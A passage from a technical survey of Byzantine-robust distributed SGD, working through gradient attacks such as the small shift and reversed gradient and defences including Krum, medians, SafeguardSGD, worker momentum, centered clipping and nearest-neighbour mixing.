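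In practice, though, the low-noise assumption fails. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* measured noise too high for Multi-Krum and identified the small shift as an attack that can exploit this weakness in the rules. Bulyan's bound on each coordinate does not depend on low noise and held throughout the CIFAR-10 test, but the attack still halved accuracy.

Another reviewer objected to the claim that the attack defeats all existing defences, since the paper had not considered DRACO. This objection is entirely correct, because DRACO recovers the honest sum exactly, however small the shift is.

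### A small distance is no guarantee of descent

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta had shown in 2018 that the coordinate-wise median meets the definition of Blanchard and colleagues where the gradient is large enough. In *Fall of Empires* they turned to what happens where it is not. Their example has one parameter and five workers. The three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1. The two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. In order, the five values are

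−4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3,

and the median is −0.1. The server steps against the aggregated gradient, so it increases the parameter when the honest average calls for a decrease. By the usual measures the median has done its job. Its output is an honest value, and it lies only 0.2 from the honest average. But 0.2 is twice the length of that average, so a vector that close can still have the wrong sign.

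Xie, Koyejo and Gupta therefore proposed defining Byzantine tolerance as ⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0. They present this as a revision of earlier definitions, which they say only limit distance. That description fits much of the literature on medians, but not the definition by Blanchard and colleagues, whose condition (i) already requires a positive inner product with a margin. The new definition is a weaker form of theirs, and an aggregation rule that always returned zero would satisfy it.

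Their theorem about the median covers the hardest case, n = 2f + 1, in which the honest workers outnumber the others by one. It assumes that honest values have a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate. If the largest coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), the attackers can make the inner product negative by sending values below all the honest ones wherever gⱼ is positive and above them all wherever it is negative. When f false values lie below f + 1 honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. By a classical inequality, the smallest of n − f numbers lies at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below their average, which gives the result.

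However, the inequality applies to the spread of the sampled values, while the proof uses the standard deviation of the distribution. With only two honest workers and normal noise, the smaller value is on average 0.56σ below g, but the theorem requires σ. At g = 0.8σ, for example, the theorem's condition holds but the expected median is positive. The conclusion still holds near a stationary point, because the smallest of several noisy values is negative on average at g = 0 and, by continuity, for small positive g.

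The theorem's bound is loose for larger numbers of workers. With 13 honest workers and normal noise, the smallest value lies about 1.67σ below the mean on average, so the attack reverses any coordinate whose mean is below 1.67σ. The theorem guarantees a reversal only below 0.29σ.

The noise in honest gradients does not normally vanish at a stationary point, so a run that approaches one always ends up meeting the theorem's condition. The attack becomes easier as the run gets closer.

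The attack also works when far fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine. Suppose that 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine and know the sign of every coordinate of the true gradient, which they can compute if they have the training data. They can move the median by about 0.31σ against that sign. In the noisy million-parameter example, a typical gradient coordinate is 0.1σ, so the corresponding coordinate of the aggregate is about −0.21σ, and the inner product is about −2.1‖g‖². Every coordinate of the aggregate is within a third of a σ of its true value, but the step increases the loss about twice as fast as an exact gradient step would decrease it.

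In the experiments, 12 of 25 workers sent −ε times the average of the honest gradients while a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The attackers waited for some epochs so that training could make progress. The median failed with ε = 10 and ε = 0.1. With ε = 0, the attackers sent only zeros, and training got stuck. Training recovered only with ε = −10, when the false vectors pointed the same way as the honest average.

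### Do these results contradict Krum's theorem?

Against Krum, the attackers use the same −ε·v̄, where v̄ is the honest average, but ε has to be small because Krum ignores long reversed vectors as outliers. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta point out that Krum withstood the attacks in the 2017 experiments because those experiments tested only long reversed vectors.

Their introduction claims that the attacks succeed even when the assumptions of the earlier theorems hold. For Krum this is wrong, and their own conditions show it. Their theorem takes n − 2f = 3 and assumes:

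- every honest vector lies within ‖v̄‖ of the honest average;
- any two honest vectors are at least β apart;
- ε is small enough that ε²‖v̄‖² ≤ β²;
- there are enough honest workers, n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then outputs −ε·v̄. The last condition gives a lower limit on ε. Since (ε + 2)² is greater than 4,

ε² > 2(ε + 2)²/(n − f − 2) > 8/(n − f − 2).

The smallest squared distance between honest vectors cannot exceed the average one, which is about 2V, so β² is at most about 2V. The third condition then becomes

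‖v̄‖² ≤ β²/ε² < 2V · (n − f − 2)/8 = V(n − f − 2)/4.

The attack theorem does not conflict with Krum's theorem, because they apply to gradients of different sizes. Krum's 2017 variance condition requires ‖g‖² > η(n, f)²·V, and by the formula for η the right-hand side is always more than 2(n − f)·V. So the attack theorem requires a squared gradient norm at most one-eighth of the smallest that Krum's theorem allows. The attack theorem bounds v̄ rather than g, but v̄ and g differ by only about √(V/(n − f)), which is far too little to close the gap. The gap is much wider with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, where the attack theorem applies only if ‖v̄‖ is below 1.7√V and Krum's theorem only if ‖g‖ exceeds 59√V.

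Elsewhere in the paper, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta write that they do not consider the earlier guarantees wrong. They also make the stronger criticism that noise makes Krum's condition fail near a stationary point.

Their theorem does little to explain their own experiments, because for ε = 0.1 it needs more than 884 honest workers and the tests had 14. The distance calculation from the 2018 attack explains them better. With 11 of 25 workers Byzantine, Krum selects −ε·v̄ as long as (1 + ε)·‖v̄‖ is below about 3.3√V. This allows ‖v̄‖ up to 3√V for ε = 0.1 and up to 1.7√V for ε = 1. For ε = 10 the limit is 0.30√V, and the noise left in an average of 14 vectors has a length of 0.27√V, so the attack can succeed only in a narrow range of ‖v̄‖. This matches the experiments, where Krum failed for small ε and for ε = 1 but withstood ε = 10.

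Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested a version of the attack in which 4 of 10 workers sent −0.6 times the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median ended at 21 per cent accuracy and Krum at 12 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent that guessing would give.

### Which guarantee excludes which attack

In both 2019 attacks, as Guerraoui and colleagues write them, every Byzantine worker sends an estimate of the honest average plus ζ times an attack vector. For the small shift, that vector is −σ in every coordinate. For the reversed gradient, it is the negative of the average, so ζ = 1.1 corresponds to ε = 0.1. Researchers still use both attacks as standard tests. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) searches for the most harmful attack strength instead of fixing it in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated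 Optimization* (2026) cites the two attacks as evidence that replacing the average with a robust rule is not enough.

These attacks get past different kinds of guarantees, and neither descent nor closeness implies the other. The vector at 87° to the gradient g, discussed with the 2017 definition, met the descent condition although it was far from g. A limit on moments does not exclude such vectors, because in the noisy example an aggregate whose error is perpendicular to g and nine times as long as g is still shorter than a typical honest vector. Conversely, the median of the five workers is close to the honest average but points the wrong way.

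If noise is limited enough that the permitted distance is smaller than ‖g‖, closeness ensures descent. But a better rule alone cannot make that distance small. Bareilles and colleagues show that for every rule there are inputs on which the squared distance from the honest average is at least f/(n − 2f) times the honest spread V. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 20, that is V/3, or a distance of 0.58√V, so closeness cannot guarantee descent for gradients shorter than this. They also report an earlier result that a distance guarantee of this type implies (α, f)-resilience. Given the median example, that result must also assume a limit on noise.

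Conversely, when the noise is small compared with ‖g‖, honest vectors are at most slightly longer than g. A bound on moments then limits the aggregate's length to a fixed multiple of ‖g‖, so its error is also at most a fixed multiple of ‖g‖.

The table assumes noisy gradients, as in the measurements of real training.

| Attack | Descent condition | Distance within a multiple of √V | Each coordinate within a few σ |
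|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary vector through the average | Excludes uphill steps, but not huge sideways ones | Excluded | Excluded |
| Large error in one coordinate | Not excluded if nearly perpendicular to g | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Small shift in every coordinate | Not excluded while nearly perpendicular to g | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Slightly reversed gradient | Excluded | Excluded only if ‖g‖ is larger than the bound | Excluded only if g is large compared with σ in most coordinates |

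A rule that met the descent condition everywhere would at least prevent the small shift from holding the model away from every stationary point. In the one-parameter model, a server that treats each round separately cannot meet this condition everywhere, because near x = 1, values from a population centred on 1 with a few shifted workers look the same as honest values from a population centred slightly to one side. Karimireddy and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove that if the server does not track which worker sent what from round to round, the error does not go to zero, however long training runs.

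## 2018 to 2021: stronger convergence theorems, through saddle points and memory

The 2017 theorem guarantees only that the true gradient goes to zero, which happens at a saddle point as well as at a minimum. Its definition of resilience also applies to each round separately, so it does not rule out a small shift repeated in every round. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups proved theorems that address these weaknesses.

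### How attackers turn a saddle point into a resting place

Without Byzantine workers, SGD's noise pushes the parameters off a saddle point, as Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that attackers can prevent this even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper describes a rule by one number, Δ, the largest distance between the aggregated gradient and the true one. In every round, the attackers may make the aggregated gradient any vector within Δ of the true gradient.

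One of their examples is the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which has the same two valleys as the earlier example but without the tilt. Its minima are at x = −1 and x = 1, with a ridge at x = 0. Near the ridge, the true gradient x³ − x has magnitude at most |x|, so the attackers can make the aggregate exactly zero anywhere within Δ of the ridge. For Δ up to 1/2, training then stops at a loss of at least 9/64, more than half the height of the ridge. On a loss with a single valley, such as (x − 1)², the same attackers could stop training only within Δ/2 of the minimum.

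The other example is a saddle whose loss near the origin is ½x² − ½λy². Exact gradient descent multiplies y by 1 + γλ at every step, so it escapes the saddle unless y starts at zero. But wherever |y| ≤ Δ/λ, the attackers can cancel the y-component of the gradient. Then x shrinks to zero, y never changes, and the saddle behaves like a minimum.

A common way to leave a saddle is to jump to a random nearby point. This does not help if the jump's radius is at most Δ/λ, because every such jump lands inside the strip that the attackers control. At twice that radius, 61 per cent of jumps land in the strip, and at ten times, 13 per cent do.

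Bounding the error in each coordinate does not keep the strip narrow. When 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine, they can move the coordinate-wise median by about 0.31σ in each coordinate. If the loss falls away from the saddle along one coordinate axis, the strip extends 0.31σ/λ to each side. If it falls away along a diagonal to which d = 80,000 coordinates contribute equally, the errors combine to 0.31σ√d, or about 88σ, and the strip is 283 times as wide.

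### Escaping with larger jumps

Yin and colleagues propose a method called ByzantinePGD, short for Byzantine perturbed gradient descent. It works with any rule whose error is at most Δ:

1. The server takes ordinary steps until the aggregated gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It jumps to a random point within a radius r and takes more steps from there.
3. If the parameters then move at least a distance R, the server concludes that it has left a saddle and returns to step 1.
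4. If they do not, it goes back to the stopping point and tries another jump. After a fixed number of failed tries, it outputs the stopping point.

The server uses distance to decide whether it has escaped because the loss values would also have to come from the workers, and the server would need a robust way to combine them.

The proof shows that if the loss curves downwards steeply enough in some direction, the attackers can keep the parameters stuck only when the starting point lies in a thin slab. The method sets r large enough that a random jump lands in this slab with probability at most 1/2, so the chance that ten tries all fail is below 1 in 1,000. The argument requires that the attackers cannot predict the server's random numbers, whereas Chen, Su and Xu allowed their attacker to know them.

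With γ = 1/L, a step with error Δ lowers the loss by at least (‖∇Q‖² − Δ²)/(2L). While the aggregate is longer than 3Δ, the true gradient is longer than 2Δ, so each step lowers the loss by at least 3Δ²/(2L). Since the loss cannot fall below its minimum, the method stops within a number of rounds proportional to 1/Δ².

At the output, the true gradient is at most 4Δ long, and the curvature in every direction is at least −C·Δ^(2/5)·d^(1/5)·log(10/Δ), for a constant C. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method given only gradients with errors of up to Δ can guarantee a gradient shorter than Δ/2 or a curvature above −√Δ/2. The gradient bound is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible, but a better curvature bound may exist.

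The curvature bound is weak in practice because C is at least 1,900 times the smoothness constant L. If L and the rate at which the curvature changes are both 1, the curvature is never below −1 even without the theorem. With 80,000 parameters, the theorem improves on that limit only when Δ is smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem is better read as a description of how the error scales.

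They also calculate Δ for three rules when each worker computes its gradient from all of its b training examples. The part of the error caused by Byzantine workers is of order (f/n)·√(d/b) for the coordinate-wise median, (f/n)·d/√b for the trimmed mean, and √(f/n)/√b for iterative filtering, which removes vectors that create excess variance in some direction. Filtering thus removes the dependence on d that the 2018 attack exploited. But it works only if at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, and Karimireddy and colleagues considered it too slow for large models.

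### Judging workers by everything they have sent

Allen-Zhu and colleagues use mini-batches instead of full gradients, and their error bound has no floor. In their method, SafeguardSGD, the server sums each worker's gradients over a window of rounds. It picks a reference worker whose sum lies within a threshold of more than half of the sums, and removes every worker whose sum is more than twice the threshold away from the reference worker's. It then averages the remaining workers' gradients and adds a little random noise to help escape saddle points. The server runs this test over both a short and a long window, because lowering the loss and escaping saddle points take different numbers of rounds.

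The sums make a repeated shift visible. After T rounds, the sums of two honest workers are about √(2TV) apart, because noise from different rounds partly cancels. In a single round, 4 of 20 workers can shift every coordinate by about 0.16σ without standing out. That shift has length 0.16√V, and over T rounds it adds up to 0.16T√V. It exceeds the distance between honest sums after about 78 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds it is 3.6 times as large.

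The theorem uses a much more cautious threshold so that the algorithm almost never removes an honest worker. With 20 workers and a 1 per cent chance of error, catching this shift would take more than 200,000 rounds. In their experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead set the thresholds by first running the task on an honest worker.

Attackers who stay below the threshold can do only limited damage. For example, if the loss is a bowl with curvature 1, the gradient changes by exactly as much as the parameters have moved, and part of that movement is the sum of past errors. The harm from a new error therefore depends on how closely its direction matches that of this sum, and the server limits the sum's length. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues does not apply because this limit grows like √T, as honest noise does, whereas a Δ-bounded attacker can add an error of length Δ in the same direction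 in every round.

The theorem uses units in which the smoothness constants and the bound on the noise equal 1. Up to logarithmic factors, after

T ≈ (f²/n² + 1/n) · d · (Q(x₁) − Q_min)/ε⁴

rounds, at least a constant fraction of the rounds visited points where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is below −√ε. Here ε can be as small as desired. With 20 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, the bracket is 0.09 instead of 0.05, so training needs about 1.8 times as many rounds as it would without attackers. If a small gradient is enough, the factor d disappears and one window suffices.

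In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 4 Byzantine workers among 10, SafeguardSGD reached 91.8 per cent accuracy under the small shift, the same as training without attackers. Under the attack designed specifically against it, in which the attackers sent −0.6 times the gradient, the server caught none of them and accuracy fell to 89.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 60 per cent under this attack and 68 per cent under the small shift. When the attackers sent −0.7 times the gradient, the server sometimes caught them and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered.

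The guarantee assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout a window and that the noise in honest workers' gradients never exceeds a fixed length, or at least has very thin tails. Karimireddy and colleagues object that real gradient noise often has heavy tails and that removing a worker permanently is risky. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe a version that readmits all workers after each long window, which helps when a machine fails only temporarily. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that this version is sensitive to the window length.

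### A local minimum need not be a good one

Both theorems establish convergence to points where the gradient is small and no direction curves sharply downwards. The bad minimum of the two-valley landscape is also such a point. The experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that even a global minimum of the training loss can give a poor model.

The safeguard also leaves attackers able to influence which minimum training reaches. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total error they add over T rounds can have a squared length of (f²/n²)·T, compared with T/n for the honest noise. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, these are 0.04T and 0.05T, so the attackers' error can be almost as large as the honest noise, and they choose its direction.

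A short attack is also hard to detect. In the two-valley example, four rounds of pushing were enough to send training to the bad minimum. No sum would cross the threshold that early if each false vector were no farther from the true gradient than an honest one can be. Perturbation does not prevent the attack either, because it ensures that the parameters leave the saddle but not that they leave on the better side.

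### Failures without any attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues first show that the standard rules can fail even when every worker is honest. In their simplest example, each worker sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median of an odd number of workers always return +1 or −1. These errors cancel over many rounds because both values are equally likely.

They do not cancel if one value is more common. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels in the one-parameter model are 0 and 40 per cent are 2, so the best prediction is 0.8. With 21 honest workers and one example each, the median follows the majority label, which is 0 in about 83 per cent of rounds. Training settles near 0.35 instead of 0.8. Adding workers makes this worse, because the more common label is then in the majority more often.

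Karimireddy and colleagues showed the same effect on images. They built a version of MNIST in which each digit class is half as common as the one before it, and gave 16 honest workers one image each per round. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached about 75 per cent accuracy, which is the share of the two most common classes. The central vector rarely came from the other eight classes, so the model never learned them. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

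Their third example is a continuous, long-tailed distribution with density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1. Its mean is 1.5 but its median is 1.26, so the median misestimates the mean no matter how many workers take part. They consider these rules adequate for standard image tasks with large mini-batches, where the noise is nearly normal, but advise caution with language data and rare classes.

### What a server without memory cannot tell apart

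The main theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues covers every method whose result does not depend on which worker sent which vector. This includes any method that uses only the current round, such as Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. For each such method, there is a bowl-shaped loss with curvature μ on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by order (f/n)·V/μ.

The proof constructs two training problems that look the same to the server. In the first, all workers are honest, and each sends a value far below μx with probability f/(6n) and μx otherwise. In the second, honest workers always send μx and the Byzantine workers send the low values. If no round contains more than f low values, the server receives the same collection of numbers in both problems. The two problems have different minima, so the server's answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

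This argument requires f to be at least 4(1 + log T), so that the number of rare values is unlikely to exceed f in any round. For 10,000 rounds, that means at least 41 Byzantine workers. The theorem does not cover 20 workers of whom 4 are Byzantine, but the conclusion still holds there, which can be proved with a slightly different pair of problems.

In the earlier one-parameter model with labels 0 and 2 and one example per worker, Byzantine workers can make two different problems look identical to a memoryless server. In the first problem, half the labels are 2, all 20 workers are honest and the best prediction is 1. In the second, 42 per cent of the labels are 2, 16 workers are honest and the best prediction is 0.84. In each round of the second problem, the four Byzantine workers see the honest gradients and choose how many of themselves report the label 2. They can make the total number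 of 2s follow exactly the same distribution as in the first problem. The hardest round to match is one in which all 20 workers report a 2. This has probability 0.5²⁰ in the first problem. In the second, all 16 honest workers must draw a 2, which has probability 0.42¹⁶, and the two are equal (the exact share is 42.04 per cent). Because the server cannot distinguish the problems, its prediction is off by at least 0.08 in at least one of them, however long training runs.

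A server that keeps records of each worker's reports can tell the two problems apart. In the first problem, every worker reports a 2 about half the time. In the second, 16 workers do so 42 per cent of the time, so the other four must do so about 82 per cent of the time to keep the overall share at half. After 400 rounds, chance moves a worker's share by only about 2.5 percentage points.

This only works if the set of Byzantine workers stays the same from round to round. If the set could change, the lower bound would apply to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot change or multiply their identities. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that memoryless rules have the stronger guarantee in theory, because they allow Byzantine workers to swap identities between rounds, but that the small shift defeats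 them in practice.

### Momentum at the workers

The server does not need to keep the records itself. With worker momentum, each honest worker i sends a running average of its own gradients,

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ,

where β is between 0 and 1. The server aggregates these vectors with any robust rule. If the rule were the average, it would make no difference whether the workers or the server computed the momentum. With a robust rule the order matters, because only worker momentum reduces the noise before the server compares the vectors.

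A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ. Because the noise is independent across rounds, its variance is multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = (1 − β)/(1 + β). The standard deviation of honest noise therefore falls from σ to σ·√((1 − β)/(1 + β)), and the shift that 4 of 20 workers can hide falls in the same proportion.

| β | Honest noise | Hidden shift, 4 of 20 Byzantine | Equivalent increase in mini-batch size |
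|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 0.16σ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.037σ | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.071σ | 0.011σ | 199 |
| 0.999 | 0.022σ | 0.004σ | 1,999 |

Byzantine workers can repeat their shift in every round, but averaging does not make it larger. When β is 0.99, a repeated shift of 0.16σ is more than two standard deviations of the averaged honest gradients away from their mean, so a robust rule can discard it more easily.

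*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* credits El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault with the first paper on this use of momentum. They proved that worker momentum reduces the noise-to-gradient ratio on which the variance condition depends. They also tested it in 736 training configurations, with two attacks and six defences, running each configuration five times. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20 per cent, momentum always raised it again, by at least 20 per cent in more than 60 per cent of those cases.

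Momentum makes the variance condition easier to meet but does not guarantee it. With 18 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, Multi-Krum needs noise below about 0.08 times the gradient's length. If the true gradient stays steady, a β of 0.99 raises this limit to about 1.2 for the raw gradients. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* measured noise above 0.9 times the gradient's length even with mini-batches of 256 images, so the margin would be slim. In the noisy million-parameter example, β would have to be about 0.9998.

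The benefit also depends on the true gradient staying steady. If it reversed direction every round, a β of 0.9 would shrink it to about 5 per cent of its length but the noise only to 23 per cent, so the ratio would get worse. A high β also makes the average out of date. Its gradients are about 1/(1 − β) rounds old, and each round moves the parameters by γ‖m‖, so the average can be wrong by up to Lγ‖m‖/(1 − β). The theorem of Karimireddy and colleagues therefore sets 1 − β = 8Lγ, which keeps this error to about an eighth of the length of m.

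### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping, which does not look for a middle value. The server starts from a guess v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

The server leaves vectors within a radius τ of the guess unchanged and shortens the others' difference from the guess to length τ. The f Byzantine workers can therefore move the result by at most fτ/n. A rare but honest vector still moves the result in its own direction, so the model can learn uncommon classes. Class imbalance did not affect the rule in the test with unbalanced digits.

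The radius τ has to balance two errors. A larger τ gives the Byzantine workers more influence, up to (f/n)τ, and a smaller τ distorts honest vectors more, by an amount of order ρ²/τ, where ρ is the typical distance between two honest vectors. The two errors are equal when τ = ρ·√(n/f), which makes the squared error of order (f/n)·ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this order if the only assumption is that the honest variance is bounded.

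Their guarantee for the rule is much weaker than this calculation suggests. It requires f/n to be at most 0.1, and it bounds the squared error by 4,000·(f/n)·ρ² after enough repetitions, which is 400ρ² with 2 Byzantine workers among 20. Picking a random honest worker would give a squared error of about ρ²/2, 800 times smaller. They did not try to optimise these constants. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* criticises the low limit on f and calls it impractical to require the server to know the variance of the gradients in advance.

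A radius that does not adapt to the honest vectors causes a further problem. If 16 honest workers send the same vector and the server's guess already equals it, four Byzantine workers can still move the result by 0.2τ. The honest vectors have no spread, so no finite multiple of their spread can bound this error. Centered clipping with a fixed radius therefore does not satisfy (f, κ)-robustness, the criterion that later work adopted, for any finite κ.

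### Convergence without an error floor

With worker momentum and any rule whose squared error is at most c·(f/n)·ρ², Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of order

√( (V/T) · (1/n + c·f/n) ).

This goes to zero as T grows, without a variance condition. The theorem sets both the learning rate and 1 − β in proportion to 1/√T, so both shrink for longer runs. The noise in the momentum vectors also goes to zero, and so does the size of the shift that attackers can hide in it. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine and an ideal c of 1, training would need about five times as many rounds as without attackers. With 2 Byzantine workers and the proven c of 4,000, it would need about 8,000 times as many. A variant that also corrects for the age of the gradients in the average converges faster, at the rate T^(−2/3).

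The guarantee covers only the size of the gradient, so unlike the theorem for SafeguardSGD, it allows training to end at a saddle point. But it assumes only bounded variance, so the noise in honest workers' gradients can have heavy tails.

In the CIFAR-10 tests, 25 workers trained ResNet-20, with 5 Byzantine workers in most attacks and 11 in the reversed-gradient attack. Both numbers exceed the 0.1 share of Byzantine workers that the clipping theorem allows. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centered clipping did best, and under the small-shift and reversed-gradient attacks it ended close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

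Clipping also gave good accuracy without momentum for radii between 0.1 and 1,000. A radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing, which would make the rule equivalent to plain averaging. These attacks keep their vectors close to the honest ones, so they hardly test clipping. Averaging had also done best against the small shift in the tests by Baruch and colleagues.

Researchers still apply robust rules to the workers' momentum vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) does so for Muon, a newer optimiser that transforms the momentum before each step.

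All of this assumes that honest workers draw from the same data. If their data differ, averaging over time does not remove the resulting differences between their vectors. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, point out that the workers' momentum vectors then drift apart, which can break the robust rule. They instead apply momentum at the server, after aggregation, so phones and other devices that take part only occasionally need not store anything between rounds. Server momentum reduces the number of rounds, but the method is only as resilient as its aggregation rule, because the server still compares raw gradients.

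## 2022 to 2026: error measured against the spread of honest gradients

Honest workers with different data send different gradients even when they compute them without noise, and the 2017 definition does not cover this case. From 2022 on, researchers instead compared the aggregate with the average of the honest vectors in the same round and measured the error relative to how far apart those vectors were.

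### A definition without a noise condition

Take any set S of n − f received vectors. Let v̄ be their average, and let the spread of S be their average squared distance from v̄. *Fixing by Mixing* calls an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible inputs v₁, …, vₙ and for every such set S,

‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − v̄‖² ≤ κ · spread(S).

The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which n − f workers are honest. The inequality does not involve probabilities or the true gradient, and it does not limit the noise. A smaller κ means a more accurate rule.

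An earlier definition, from *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), bounds the error by λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. Any (f, κ)-robust rule satisfies this definition with λ = √(κ/2). For the coordinate-wise median with 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, the 2022 analysis gave λ = 5 in large models, and the newer analysis gives 1.9.

Bareilles and colleagues report that (f, κ)-robustness implies the 2017 definition. The implication needs a limit on the noise. Suppose the honest gradients are independent, with mean g and total variance V = dσ². Their average v̄ then has mean g, and their expected spread is slightly below V. By (f, κ)-robustness, E‖F − v̄‖² < κV, so E F lies within √κ·√d·σ of g. The descent condition therefore holds with sin α = √κ·√d·σ/‖g‖ if √κ·√d·σ < ‖g‖, which is the limit on the noise. The moment bounds need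 no such limit, because the length of F is at most a fixed multiple of the summed lengths of the honest vectors.

This argument replaces Krum's old constant η(n, f) with the much smaller √κ, which applies to the version of Krum that drops one vector fewer. With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, the constant falls from 9.55 to 2.8. With 27 of 57, it falls from 209 to 7.6, so honest noise can be up to 13 per cent as long as the gradient, instead of 0.5 per cent. If the 2018 experiments were as noisy as the later measurements, mini-batches of about 12,000 images would have met the new condition, whereas the old one required nine million. The 2017 theorem was far more pessimistic than necessary, but even the new bound did not cover those runs.

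### The limit that no rule can beat

Suppose that 16 of 20 workers send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest workers could also be the four that sent 1 and 12 of those that sent 0. Their average is then 0.25 and their spread is 0.1875. The rule's squared error is 0.0625, a third of the spread, so κ cannot be below 0.33. With general n and f, the same argument gives

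κ ≥ f/(n − 2f),

and shows that no rule is (f, κ)-robust for any finite κ unless n > 2f.

A server that prepares for four attackers can introduce error even when there are none. If all 20 workers in the same example are honest, the right answer is 0.2, but the rule still returns 0. Its squared error is 0.04, a quarter of the spread of all 20 values. The general ratio is f/(n − f), a limit that Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) cite from earlier work in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*.

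### Krum and MultiKrum

Any κ large enough to satisfy the inequality is valid, so a published value may be much larger than necessary. Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest value that works, which is the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all inputs and all sets S. They give upper and lower bounds on κ* for Krum and MultiKrum.

The upper bound for Krum takes three steps. First, Krum's output x has the lowest score of all vectors, so its score is no higher than the average score within S. It follows that the squared distances from x to its n − f nearest vectors (counting x itself) average at most twice the spread. Next, at least n − 2f of those vectors belong to S. Averaged over these alone, the squared distance to x is at most 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the spread, and the squared distance to v̄ is at most (n − f)/(n − 2f) times the spread. Finally, the triangle inequality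 adds the two distances, which gives

κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f).

With 4 of 20 workers Byzantine, this is 7.8. *Fixing by Mixing* had proved 8.

The lower bound comes from an example in which nine workers send 1 and eleven send 0. Krum returns 0, because the zeros have more close neighbours. If the honest workers are the nine that send 1 and seven of those that send 0, their average is 0.5625, and Krum's squared error is 1.29 times their spread. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians also return 0, so the same lower bound applies to them.

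MultiKrum's upper bound falls as m, the number of vectors it averages, grows, so Bareilles and colleagues focus on m = n − f, which is 16 in this example. Suppose four honest workers send −1, the other twelve send 0, and four Byzantine workers send a value just below 1. The Byzantine values score slightly better than the −1s, so MultiKrum averages them with the zeros. It returns about 0.25 when the honest average is −0.25, and the squared error is about 1.33 times the spread.

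| Rule, with 4 of 20 Byzantine | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum, m = 16 | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.29 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 |

Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which MultiKrum did better than Krum, but their theorem doesn't yet prove that MultiKrum is more robust. The two ranges in the table overlap, as they do for every n and f, because MultiKrum's upper bound is always above n/(n − 2f) and Krum's lower bound is always below it.

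The multivariate Huber estimator, a relative of centered clipping, has a much smaller coefficient. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives κ = 2f/(n − 3f) for it, which is 1.0 in this example, three times the theoretical minimum.

### Mixing neighbours before aggregating

As the share of Byzantine workers shrinks, the best possible κ shrinks with it, but the κ of Krum and the medians does not shrink in the same way. Suppose ten honest workers send −1, ten send 1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends 1. All three rules return 1, which is a full standard deviation from the honest average of 0. The Byzantine worker decides the result because these rules select a central vector, and here no honest vector is central.

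*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a remedy that works with any rule, nearest-neighbour mixing:

1. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies the chosen rule, such as Krum or the median, to the n averages.

In the example, each vector has 20 neighbours. A worker that sent 1 has eleven 1s and nine −1s among its neighbours, so the server replaces its value with 0.1. A worker that sent −1 has ten of each, and its value becomes 0. Krum and the medians now return 0.1 instead of 1, so the squared error falls by a factor of 100.

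The proof rests on counting. The neighbours of an honest vector and the honest set both contain n − f members, so they differ in at most f members on each side. False vectors among the neighbours are also closer than the honest ones they displaced. This limits how far the mixed vectors lie from the true honest average: their mean squared distance from it is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original spread. If the rule had coefficient κ, the combination has at most

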